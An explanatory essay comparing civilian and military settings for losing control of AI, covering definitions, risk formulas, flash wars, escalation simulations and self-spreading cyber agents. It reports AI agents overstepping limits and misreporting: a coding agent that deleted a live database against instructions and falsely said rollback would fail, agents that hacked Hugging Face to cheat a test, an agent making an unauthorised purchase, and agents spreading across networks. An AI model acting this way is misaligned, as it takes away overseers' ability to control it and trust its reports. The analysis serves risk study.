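# Where control of AI is most likely to be lost: civilian infrastructure and the economy, or the military

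## What loss of control means and where AI is deployed

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each raised this worry, but for most of the time since, it concerned machines that nobody had built. It became practical once companies began to sell AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using whatever software tools they have, often with nobody checking each step.

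Some experts think severe loss of control will never happen, because AI will not become capable enough or because monitoring will catch problems in time. Those who take the risk seriously disagree about where it is greatest. Some think control will most likely be lost in civilian life through the ordinary spread of automation, as banks, power grids, freight companies and government offices each hand over a little more. Others think the armed forces are the more dangerous setting, because AI there is close to weapons and delay gives an adversary an advantage. The dispute is partly about what counts as losing control, which the main official documents define differently, and partly about what people already let AI systems do.

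### Two definitions and a deleted database

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines loss of control as the risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". GPAI is general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. AI companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter matters only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains. Those that sign agree to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

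The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses a stricter definition. Its 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition had "no clear path to regaining control" instead. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether a disaster counted if people could recover from it, but only with great difficulty and expense. The 2026 wording includes such disasters.

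The two definitions classify small failures differently. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes for the time being, but on the ninth day, Tom's Hardware reported, he found that it had deleted a live company database. When he asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that a rollback would not work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin then recovered the data himself with a rollback, and he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed.

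Read literally, the EU wording covers Lemkin's case, because he gave a clear instruction and could not rely on the agent to follow it. He regained control quickly and with little difficulty, so the Safety Report's wording does not cover it.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the EU code meant loss of control to include incidents as minor as the wiping of one customer's database. Their first reason is that no detailed scenario in the research literature treats such a minor incident as loss of control. This is fairly weak evidence of the drafters' intent, since people who write scenarios pick dramatic ones. Their second, stronger reason is that the code lists loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Wiping one customer's database meets neither condition. The code also defines a category of risk for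 companies to assess, rather than a test for classifying incidents afterwards, so a wiped database can be good evidence that the risk exists without being an instance of it.

How serious the events of 2026 look depends on which definition is used. In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and data, apparently to find the answers. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on the 19th. Hindustan Times reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and gave this as his example. The same article cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August.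 A count that high requires a broader definition than the Safety Report's, one that includes cases like Lemkin's.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control as they defined it. The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly refute them, because OpenAI regained control and it is arguable whether the cost was extreme. But it makes one of their supporting claims look dated, namely that agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as such an event would require.

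The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control deals with the *active* kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine human oversight. It sets aside the *passive* kind, in which people come to depend on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them, and it treats ordinary unreliability as a separate subject. These limits matter particularly for the civilian account, because much of what worries people about banks and power grids is either passive loss of control or unreliability.

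Outside AI, "loss of control" has other meanings. In road safety it can refer to a skid, and in nuclear regulation to a missing radioactive source. In US defence documents it sometimes means that an adversary has taken over a weapon, which is a different problem from a weapon that nobody controls.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues sort events by degree, using severity and persistence, instead of choosing between the definitions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set in motion. It does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

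In the mildest degree, which they call *deviation*, an AI system departs from what people wanted but does limited harm and is easy to stop. The incident with Lemkin's database is an example. They do not count deviation as loss of control. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people eventually contain it. In one military example, an AI system escalates a conflict until both sides are bombing each other. In another example, people can stop a system only by shutting down or replacing critical servers. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. Of the twelve scenarios whose cost they could estimate, eight are bounded.

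The price matters because money stands in for both measures. Stix and colleagues put each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that a loss of $550 trillion, their figure for the end of humanity, scores 100. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control sits at about $1.4 billion, which works out at 62. The cheapest scenario they plotted costs $30 billion and scores about 71. Nothing lies between the line and the nearest case, so the scenarios themselves do not show where the line should go.

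The threshold comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. The assessment set minimum losses for an event to count as national in scale. The minimum was $1 billion for a cyberattack on data, or roughly $1.4 billion after inflation, but only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues took the highest of these. Their choice is defensible if the aim is to avoid false alarms, and they say that their boundaries are not exact. But it matters for power grids, because an AI failure that blacked out a region and cost $500 million would be a national event under the department's threshold for infrastructure and only a deviation under Apollo's.

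A second difficulty is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for persistence as for severity, because persistence is so hard to price. This merges the two measures and hides cases where they would differ. A trading program might lose billions in minutes but stop as soon as someone switched it off, while an agent might quietly copy itself onto outside servers and cost nobody anything for a year. Most people would say control was more thoroughly lost in the second case, yet the first ranks far higher in dollars. Stix and colleagues list such mismatches among their open questions. The degrees are still useful as vocabulary, as long as people don't use the dollar line alone to settle arguments.

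According to Apollo, such an event is set off by some kind of malfunction, which comes in two forms. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues something other than what people intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how this can happen innocently. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal. In a *pure malfunction*, something breaks, but the system has no wrong goal. For example, when users asked OpenAI's early GPT-2 and GPT-3 models about a certain very rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

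Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions would continue even if researchers solved misalignment completely, since nobody can prove in advance that a complicated system will never fail in an unforeseen way. That seems right, and it means many more systems could cause loss of control, because a system can malfunction without being able to scheme. But a system that has only malfunctioned does not resist attempts to stop it. Whether a pure malfunction grows into loss of control depends almost entirely on what the system is connected to, how fast the damage spreads, and whether someone can shut it off.

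### Criticality, access and permissions

Bengio and colleagues break those surroundings into three features. *Criticality* is the importance of the systems the AI deals with, and it is high for an energy grid or a payment network. *Access* means the channels through which the AI can affect anything, such as an internet connection or a link to other software. *Permissions* are the actions it may take without asking, such as running code or moving money. Together with the AI's purpose, these features make up its deployment context.

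One organisation can use AI in very different contexts. Stix and colleagues take the military as their example and compare a system that transcribes archive documents with one that helps to select targets. The transcription system reads scanned pages and saves text files. If it fails, a historian gets a wrong date, and somebody can check the original. The targeting system takes in live sensor data, and its output reaches people or machines that can fire. If it fails, people may die before anyone has double-checked the output. Both systems belong to the same army, with the same physical security and secrecy, so "military AI" is too broad a category to support a claim about risk. "AI in the power sector" is also too broad, since it covers both a program that drafts letters to customers and one that opens circuit breakers.

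The features can also vary separately. A targeting system that only produces a list for an officer has high criticality and few permissions. If a short-staffed commander lets it pass the list directly to a weapons crew, its permissions grow even though the software hasn't changed. The transcription system could also become dangerous if technicians ran it on a network full of sensitive machines and let it execute code.

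Replit's case shows how people can confuse an instruction with a permission. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still write to the live database. Fortune reported that Replit afterwards began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, which limits the agent's access, and worked on a planning-only mode, which limits its permissions.

Apollo's list of high-stakes settings includes critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. The Hugging Face break-in began in AI research, during a company's own testing, and it does not fit obviously into either the civilian or the military account.

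### Where AI acts and where it advises

How many permissions people have handed over to AI depends on the kind of AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) separates task-specific AI, which engineers design for one job, from general-purpose models. Task-specific AI is older and often acts without waiting for approval. Agents built on language models (general-purpose models that work mainly with text) are much newer in these sectors. The panel thinks the shift towards agents is under way, but that AI still has trouble with physical systems and with long projects of many steps. This suggests that agents will arrive in offices and banks well before they reach control rooms.

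Surveys of AI use are only a limited guide to where control might be lost. Bengio and colleagues cite US figures in which reported use of general-purpose AI ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. They also report that the share of American workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. These figures are more than a year old in a fast-moving field. They also measure use rather than authority, so an engineer who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts the same as one who lets an agent change the settings on a turbine.

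Grid operators use machine learning mostly to forecast electricity demand and wind speed. The equipment that acts within a fraction of a second, such as the relay that disconnects a faulty line, follows fixed rules set by engineers, and few people would call it AI. Forecasts don't operate equipment directly, though a bad one can mislead the control room dispatchers, who still make the large decisions.

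Freight companies use software to plan routes, match loads to lorries and direct robots around warehouses, much of the time without anyone approving each step. Most of this software optimises a specific task, and some of it uses no machine learning. People deal with the exceptions, such as a closed port or a missing container.

The usual tool in public administration is a risk score. Tax and benefit offices use statistical models to select returns and claims for inspection. An official normally then decides the case, but the model's flag may already have delayed someone's payment. Public bodies now also use language models for clerical work, to summarise files and draft replies.

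AI and simpler automated systems act most freely in trading and payments. Trading firms have let programs place orders without individual approval for decades, and card companies let models decline purchases on the spot. Banks are more cautious about agents. Hindustan Times reports that several US banks are restricting what their own agents can reach and reviewing how they would stop one that exceeded its authority. India's central bank published draft guidance in June 2026 under which financial firms would classify their models by autonomy and the actions they can take, and would keep the means to override or switch them off. Stix and colleagues recount that Operator, an OpenAI agent for consumers, has already bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before any purchase.

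Armed forces also use both older automated systems and newer AI. Since the 1980s, ships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and these too follow fixed rules. Machine-learning software picks out vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images, usually for an analyst or officer who then decides what to do. Language models do staff work such as summarising intelligence, and the Pentagon's AI strategy calls for faster adoption in all areas. Outsiders know least about what these systems are permitted to do without human approval, which is the feature that matters most for loss of control. A bank has to explain its models to a regulator, which may publish its findings, but an army has good reasons to keep its targeting software's permissions secret.

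## The two accounts and what they disagree about

The two accounts could both be true, because the civilian account is mainly about how often people will lose control of AI and the military account is mainly about how bad the results will be. It is hard to find an author who defends either account in full or ranks the two settings against each other. Most writers argue for one or two of the premises, often while discussing something else.

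### The civilian account

1. Civilian life contains many more AI systems than the armed forces do.
2. Civilian systems go through less testing before use.
3. Nobody can halt all of them.
4. They can fail together.
5. So people are more likely to lose control in civilian life than in the military.

Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation, probably comes closest to giving the whole account. His *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which almost a quarter said they used agents at least moderately. Jackson also draws on Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated technologies. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in a system with many interacting parts and little slack, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems,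 so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents".

This supports the civilian account less than it seems to. Perrow's argument applies just as well to an air defence network, which also has many interacting parts and little slack. Jackson is mostly worried about the cost of incidents that each fall well short of a national catastrophe but could cancel out the benefits of AI if there were enough of them. Even a thousand such incidents, though expensive, would not mean that people had lost control if they ended each one within a day.

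The second premise is supported by evidence that civilian testing is patchy. Bengio and colleagues point out that one general-purpose model can be used in many sectors, and neither its developer nor any regulator can see everything people do with it. This makes the model very difficult to test thoroughly before release, and fixing it afterwards disrupts the businesses that depend on it. In the Deloitte survey, only one firm in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

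None of this shows that armed forces test their systems better. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that competition will push states to field autonomous cyber weapons before they have fully tested them. Military standards can also set precedents for how engineers evaluate civilian systems, and civilian testing can influence military testing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives the example of the US Department of Defense's safety standard, which sets thresholds for acceptable risk. The claim that civilian systems are less tested than military ones is therefore the premise with the weakest support.

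"Nobody can halt them all" could mean that nobody has the authority, or that halting them would do too much harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the second argument. Once markets and essential services run on AI, switching it off would be like switching off the power grid, and the harm would grow as people came to depend on it more. The paper also applies this argument to armed forces, because a country that removed AI from its military would put its security at risk. Only the argument about authority separates the two settings, because an army, unlike an economy, has a chain of command.

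For the fourth premise, Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University describes how a failure might spread in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*. In his hypothetical example, an AI system that balances a power grid faces a heat wave unlike any in its data. It calculates that cutting off a whole region is the best option, and this sets off further failures. His real cases, the Texas power crisis of 2021 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, are analogies, and he says that AI was not the central cause of the Texas crisis. Bailey also describes one failure that spreads, whereas the premise is stronger if many systems can fail at once for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have raised this concern about AI agents but have little evidence on it so far.

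Bailey doesn't compare infrastructure with the military, although he is an officer in the Army Reserve and has written a book about autonomous weapons.

### The military account

1. Military AI works close to weapons.
2. Adversaries and the speed of combat shorten the intervention window, which is the time people have to stop a failure before the harm is done.
3. Secrecy hides faults.
4. So when people lose control of a military system, the results are worse.

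*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) states the first premise most boldly, arguing that in military settings, failures of alignment "transform from inconveniences to existential threats". An older and more cautious version comes from EFF (2018), an American digital-rights group. EFF worried that AI in weapons and command systems would run on insecure computers, because attackers had the advantage over defenders, and it warned of accidental wars. It advised armed forces to concentrate on uses outside the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, such as logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity. That advice makes sense only if the danger comes from what the AI does rather than from who owns it.

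Dubber and Lazar partly disagree with the other account about weapons. A physical weapon that escapes control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so they think one rogue machine would be more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. They add that nuclear-armed states have said they would prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. Their argument works well against the scenario of a single runaway drone, but less well against escalation, where the AI's mistake starts a fight and people supply the fuel and ammunition themselves.

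*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Project Maven, the US military's programme for finding targets with AI, and says that such systems already make targeting decisions faster than people can verify them. But if an officer still has to approve each target, faster software reduces the time people have to intervene only when the officer stops checking properly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains that armed forces might accept weaker checks because commanders hear that they must use AI this way in case the other side is doing so, even if the companies that sell the tools have exaggerated the threat.

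War could also make militaries more cautious about AI. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) studied civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that don't set great powers directly against each other. They think such conflicts could lead governments to deploy AI hastily and give it more autonomy. But a commander whose life depends on a system might prefer a slower and more predictable one, and they leave open which effect is stronger. Civilian systems can have adversaries too. Bailey describes an attacker who feeds false sensor data to the AI that manages a power supply, causing blackouts.

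The premise about secrecy has the fewest defenders. Kempkey and colleagues argue that war makes failures harder to notice and trace, but they blame rushed deployment and the many AI and human agents acting on each other. EFF comes closer to the premise by urging armed forces to share their safety research with academic and civilian researchers. The premise is plausible, since outsiders can't find faults in software they never see. But an army can test its software thoroughly in secret, so the effect of secrecy depends on how good its own testers are.

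### How both accounts can be true

Stix and colleagues say that a malfunction isn't necessarily more likely in a high-stakes setting, but that it will probably do more harm there. A simple formula keeps these two things apart:

expected loss per year = number of systems × yearly failure rate × chance of not stopping a failure in time × loss when nobody stops it

Expected loss here means the average over many years. The numbers in this table are invented, and only show how the formula works.

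| | Civilian | Military | Military, with better stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly failure rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of not stopping in time | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Loss when not stopped | $1 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Unstopped failures per year | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |

In the civilian column, 100 of the 10,000 systems fail each year, and people stop all but one of them in time. In the military column, one system fails each year, and people fail to stop it about once a decade. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one unstopped failure in a year is about 63% on the civilian side and about 10% on the military side. Loss of control is therefore much more likely on the civilian side but more dangerous on the military side, where the expected loss is ten times as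 high.

In the last column, the armed forces have become as good as civilians at stopping failures, and the two expected losses are equal. Military systems are as numerous and destructive as before, but people now have time to step in, or better means of doing so.

Other changes would also close the gap. The table gives both sides the same failure rate, which is unfair to the civilian account because it holds that civilian systems get less testing. If 10% of civilian systems failed each year, there would be ten unstopped failures and a loss of $10 billion, the same as in the original military column. The ranking depends on the real failure rates and on how often people would be too late to stop a failure, and nobody has measured either.

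The answer also depends on the definition of loss of control. Each unstopped civilian failure in the table costs $1 billion, just below Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control, so the civilian column contains only a costly deviation every year. If each failure cost $1.5 billion, there would be a loss of control every year. The civilian account therefore holds only if failures are large as well as frequent.

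### What the formula leaves out

Kempkey and colleagues use a similar formula for terrorism, multiplying the rate of attempts by the rate of success and the severity. They decided against one for loss of control because the mechanisms are so speculative that even rough numbers would give a false impression of precision. The formula above helps show what the two accounts disagree about, but it can't be used to work out which setting is riskier.

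It also treats failures as independent. An annual failure rate of 1% among 10,000 systems could mean 100 separate failures every year, or no failures for 99 years and then all 10,000 on the same day because they share a flaw or a supplier. The average is the same, but engineers who can deal with 100 failures spread over a year probably can't deal with 10,000 in a day. The chance of not stopping them would then be far above 1%. So the fourth premise of the civilian account, which the formula leaves out, could matter more than the other three.

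Failures in the two settings can also affect each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that disruption in one area can weaken the institutions that manage another, as when a long blackout leaves a government less able to handle a military crisis. Kempkey and colleagues don't model such interactions. They say this omission could make their total too low if pathways reinforce each other, or too high if pathways with a common cause are counted twice.

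Some losses can't sensibly be given a dollar value. Stix and colleagues could not put a cost on 28 of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios they found, and their figure of $550 trillion for human extinction would outweigh everything else in the formula. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 gives an expected loss of $55 billion a year, more than five times the invented military figure. The comparison would then depend on which setting is more likely to lead to extinction, and those probabilities are far too small for anyone to estimate from experience. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence of a harmful mechanism is not evidence that the harm could become permanent and existential. This applies both to a weapon that fires by mistake and to a power grid that fails.

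Finally, the formula counts failures, but people could lose control of AI without any. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even if every system works as intended. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that this loss of influence, usually considered a civilian danger, could also happen inside armed forces, where officers might give up their authority too gradually for anyone to notice.

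### Cases that don't fit either label

The comparison assumes that one can sort AI systems into civilian and military ones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that this is getting harder, because armed forces increasingly rely on the same cloud computing, the same general-purpose models and some of the same researchers as everyone else. Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions offers a rough test, under which a civilian object can become a lawful target if, among other conditions, it makes an effective contribution to military action. But nobody has settled how this test applies to a model or a data centre that both civilians and armed forces use.

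Suppose AI schedules the cranes at a commercial port that also handles ammunition for the army. The system is civilian in that a company runs it and can stop it, and a typical failure means late containers. During a war, the software and its permissions stay the same, but the ammunition gives an enemy a reason to attack the port, and a two-day delay could matter a great deal at the front. The system then belongs with civilian systems in how it is tested and who can halt it, but with military ones in how much time people have to intervene.

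An agent that runs an army's payroll is the reverse case. The army owns it and may keep its details secret, but it has nothing to do with weapons, and the army can correct a wrong payment the next month. The military account gives hardly any reason to worry about it more than about a supermarket's payroll agent.

Counting such systems as military can distort the comparison. Suppose the armed forces in the table also had 900 office agents, which failed as often as the targeting systems and were as hard to stop, but did almost no damage. The military would then have 1,000 systems and one unstopped failure a year, as many as the civilian side. Its expected loss would still be about $10 billion, but loss of control would no longer be more likely on the civilian side. The civilian total has the same problem if it includes every chatbot that drafts letters. Both totals should include only systems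 that could cause serious harm.

*Are We Building 'The Entity'?* (2026), an article on Military.com, also makes it harder to describe military AI as concentrated. It reports that the US armed forces have many separate systems for particular missions and no single AI in charge of operations. It warns that these systems could together shape decisions faster than oversight can adapt, which sounds much like the civilian account.

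A commercial satellite network used by both households and an army is even harder to classify as civilian or military. If AI manages the network's traffic, a single fault could cut off farmers and front-line troops at the same time. The company that owns the network can switch the AI off, but doing so might leave soldiers without communications during a battle, so its engineers may hesitate or a government may forbid it. The enemy also has reason to interfere with the network. The civilian account covers the large number of dependent users and the harm from switching the AI off, while the military account covers the adversary and the short time to intervene, so classifying the network under only one account would leave out major risks.

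## The case that military deployment is more dangerous

Few people dispute that weapons make failures worse. But armed forces have a chain of command that can order almost anything to stop, so anyone who argues that military deployment is more dangerous also has to explain why that authority might not be enough to prevent a loss of control.

### Speed and the "flash war"

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to each other's orders faster than people could follow. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Army of None* (2018) that automated armed forces could react to each other in a similar way and escalate into a "flash war". The crash is only an analogy, since it involved no weapons and most of the programs followed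 fairly simple rules.

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed drones, and each lets its drones fire first if an attack seems imminent. One drone switches on its targeting radar to get a better look at a boat. The other navy's software classifies this as preparation for an attack and jams the radar. The first navy's software treats jamming as the start of an attack, as its designers intended, and the drone fires. If each response takes two seconds and a duty officer needs three minutes to understand what is happening, the drones will have made 90 moves before anyone gives an order.

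This can happen without either system malfunctioning. Each follows rules that its own navy has tested. The trouble comes from how the two sets of rules interact, which the navies can't test beforehand because each keeps its rules secret from the other. This makes the premise about secrecy stronger than it first looked, because even a military with testers good enough to find its own faults in secret can't get hold of the enemy's software.

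The chain of command is the main advantage that armed forces have over the civilian economy, but in a clash between two navies, it lets each admiral stop only their own side's drones. A navy that stops alone may lose its ships, so each admiral needs to know that the other will stop too, and nobody has authority over both. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone with a circuit breaker, whereas two navies have at best a hotline, which works only as fast as the people who answer it.

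Such a clash would more likely be a short skirmish than become a war within minutes. Share orders cost almost nothing and take effect at once, but ships take hours or days to arrive, and drones run out of missiles. After the skirmish, political leaders would have some time to decide whether to go on. A flash war would also need automated forces on both sides, and no such war has happened so far. Euronews (2026) cited two analysts who said that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military, but this is weak evidence because armed forces don't usually publish such things.

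Speed could still do harm over hours instead of seconds. Kempkey and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a smaller war leads to one between great powers:

chance of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × rate at which great powers get involved × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

Those who consider military deployment more dangerous argue that the risk of a great-power war was high throughout the Cold War, and that leaders kept smaller conflicts from escalating into one, sometimes only barely. It helped that the two sides could talk to each other and had hours to decide. To use invented numbers, suppose leaders defuse 95% of escalating crises, but only 90% once AI shortens their deadlines. The chance that such a crisis leads to war then doubles, from 5% to 10%. When leaders are good at defusing crises, even a small drop in their success rate greatly increases the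 danger.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

Leaders short of time may turn to AI for advice, so the quality of that advice matters. Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues ran an early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They invented eight countries and had one language model play all of them, then repeated the simulation with four other models. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis.

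All five models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and built up weapons even when unprovoked. Nuclear attacks were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers.

Those models are now obsolete. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose what it actually did, so it could bluff. Euronews reported that the chatbots almost always chose to threaten the use of nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in, even when it was losing badly.

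The strength of this evidence depends on how the game is designed. If the list of available moves includes many steps of nuclear escalation, players will probably use some of them, and a model faces no real consequences for losing a simulated city. The models were also trained on decades of Cold War strategy and many thrillers, so they may be reproducing the kind of crisis that people usually write about. Unless human experts play the same game, nobody can say whether the models are more aggressive than people would be.

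The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares AI with people in only one exercise. A team of human experts and an AI each acted as the US National Security Council during a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The AI gave long lists of recommendations that covered nearly every aspect of the crisis, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid that the human team never considered. The humans concentrated on what they thought most urgent and made the big decisions. The AI seemed overly thorough rather than aggressive, which suggests that results depend a lot on whether the model is asked to advise or to win.

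No government is known to let a chatbot choose between negotiation and nuclear war. But analysts use chatbots to help them work out what is happening, and in the spring of 2026 this nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China.

### The Chinese ship and the rush to adopt AI

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN how an intelligence report during the war with Iran wrongly warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the fullest retelling, The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had given a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, other public information and classified intercepts, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The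 analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved answered its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

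The analyst's second use of AI, to put the first use's mistaken answer into the standard report format, may have done more damage than the first. Officers might have been wary of an answer in a chat window, but as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out, they are used to trusting reports in the standard format. A report in that format normally means that an analyst has weighed the evidence.

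According to Ynet, CNN saw the danger as people acting on false information rather than AI getting out of control. That seems right, because nobody had any difficulty stopping the chatbot. People also caught the error in time, partly because it takes hours to organise a boarding party. But it isn't clear why they looked again. If officers always check the original intelligence before boarding a ship, the military's layers of review worked, although very late. Otherwise, the United States may just have been lucky that someone became suspicious.

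CNN's sources gave some reason to suspect luck. They said that different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no single standard for checking the output. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes one source as saying there was "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop would prevent the deaths of civilians or friendly troops.

The Pentagon is trying to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 it launched an AI Acceleration Strategy, under which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" force. One of the strategy's seven main projects is to develop agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. The strategy also aims to give advanced AI tools to all three million of the department's soldiers and civilians. More than 1.3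 million of them used the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*.

Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, though none of this proves that haste caused the error over the ship. Companies rush too, but a company can sometimes let a competitor go first, while a defence ministry can always say that lives depend on not falling behind. Cautious suppliers don't slow military adoption much either. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons. The government briefly banned the company and made deals with several others.

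In another case from the same war, nobody caught the mistake before an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. The strike killed 157 people, about 123 of them children, according to UN investigators cited in The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. It is less clear how far AI was to blame. The Western Journal refers to a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, poor imagery and too much reliance on Maven Smart System, the military's AI targeting software. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* draws on a Los Angeles Times report that emphasises computer systems that didn't share information and a missed note in which an analyst had apparently identified the building. These findings are compatible.

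People made such mistakes long before AI. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Western Journal that the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in the 1990s because of a bad map. He also cited an analysis that found misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties it examined from US operations in Afghanistan, so software that identified targets better than people could save many lives. This is a serious argument for military AI, but the number of mistakes depends on how many targets an army attacks as well as its error rate. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army attack three times as many targets, the army will make 50% more mistakes.

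### Cyber weapons that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar think the worst danger comes from military AI cyber agents, software that would plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human help. Unlike a runaway drone, this software never runs out of fuel, and it can copy itself. Once it has spread to many machines, no single switch can turn off every copy, and if the copies can reach each other by several routes, losing a few does not disable the rest.

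Criminals also write programs that spread, but Dubber and Lazar think states have two reasons to build more harmful ones. First, states want to be able to threaten each other's electricity, fuel and water, so a military agent would probably be designed to attack the services people need most. Second, a state could use an agent as a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills its leaders or cuts it off from the internet. This might appeal to countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Such an agent has to keep working after its owners lose contact with it, and at that point they can't stop it.

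The closest real precedent is NotPetya, a self-spreading program that did not involve AI, which Russian military hackers released in 2017 to attack Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, well above Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control. Nobody could recall it after its release, but the affected companies removed it by rebuilding their systems. By analogy, a military cyber agent could plausibly cause a bounded loss of control. A strict loss of control would require software that kept adapting as people tried to remove it.

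When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. AI tools could already help with most stages of an attack, but they were weakest at deciding on and carrying out the final action on their own, and nobody had shown that the parts would work together reliably. Such weapons look less distant after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents attacked a real company without being told to.

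Hardware somewhat limits the danger. The most capable models need powerful computers, which a water company is unlikely to have. Copies would therefore have to be smaller and less capable, or depend on a few large servers that somebody could find and unplug. This limit may be weakening. *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* (Tom's Hardware) mentions experiments by Anthropic in which agents set themselves up on different hardware and spread across a network.

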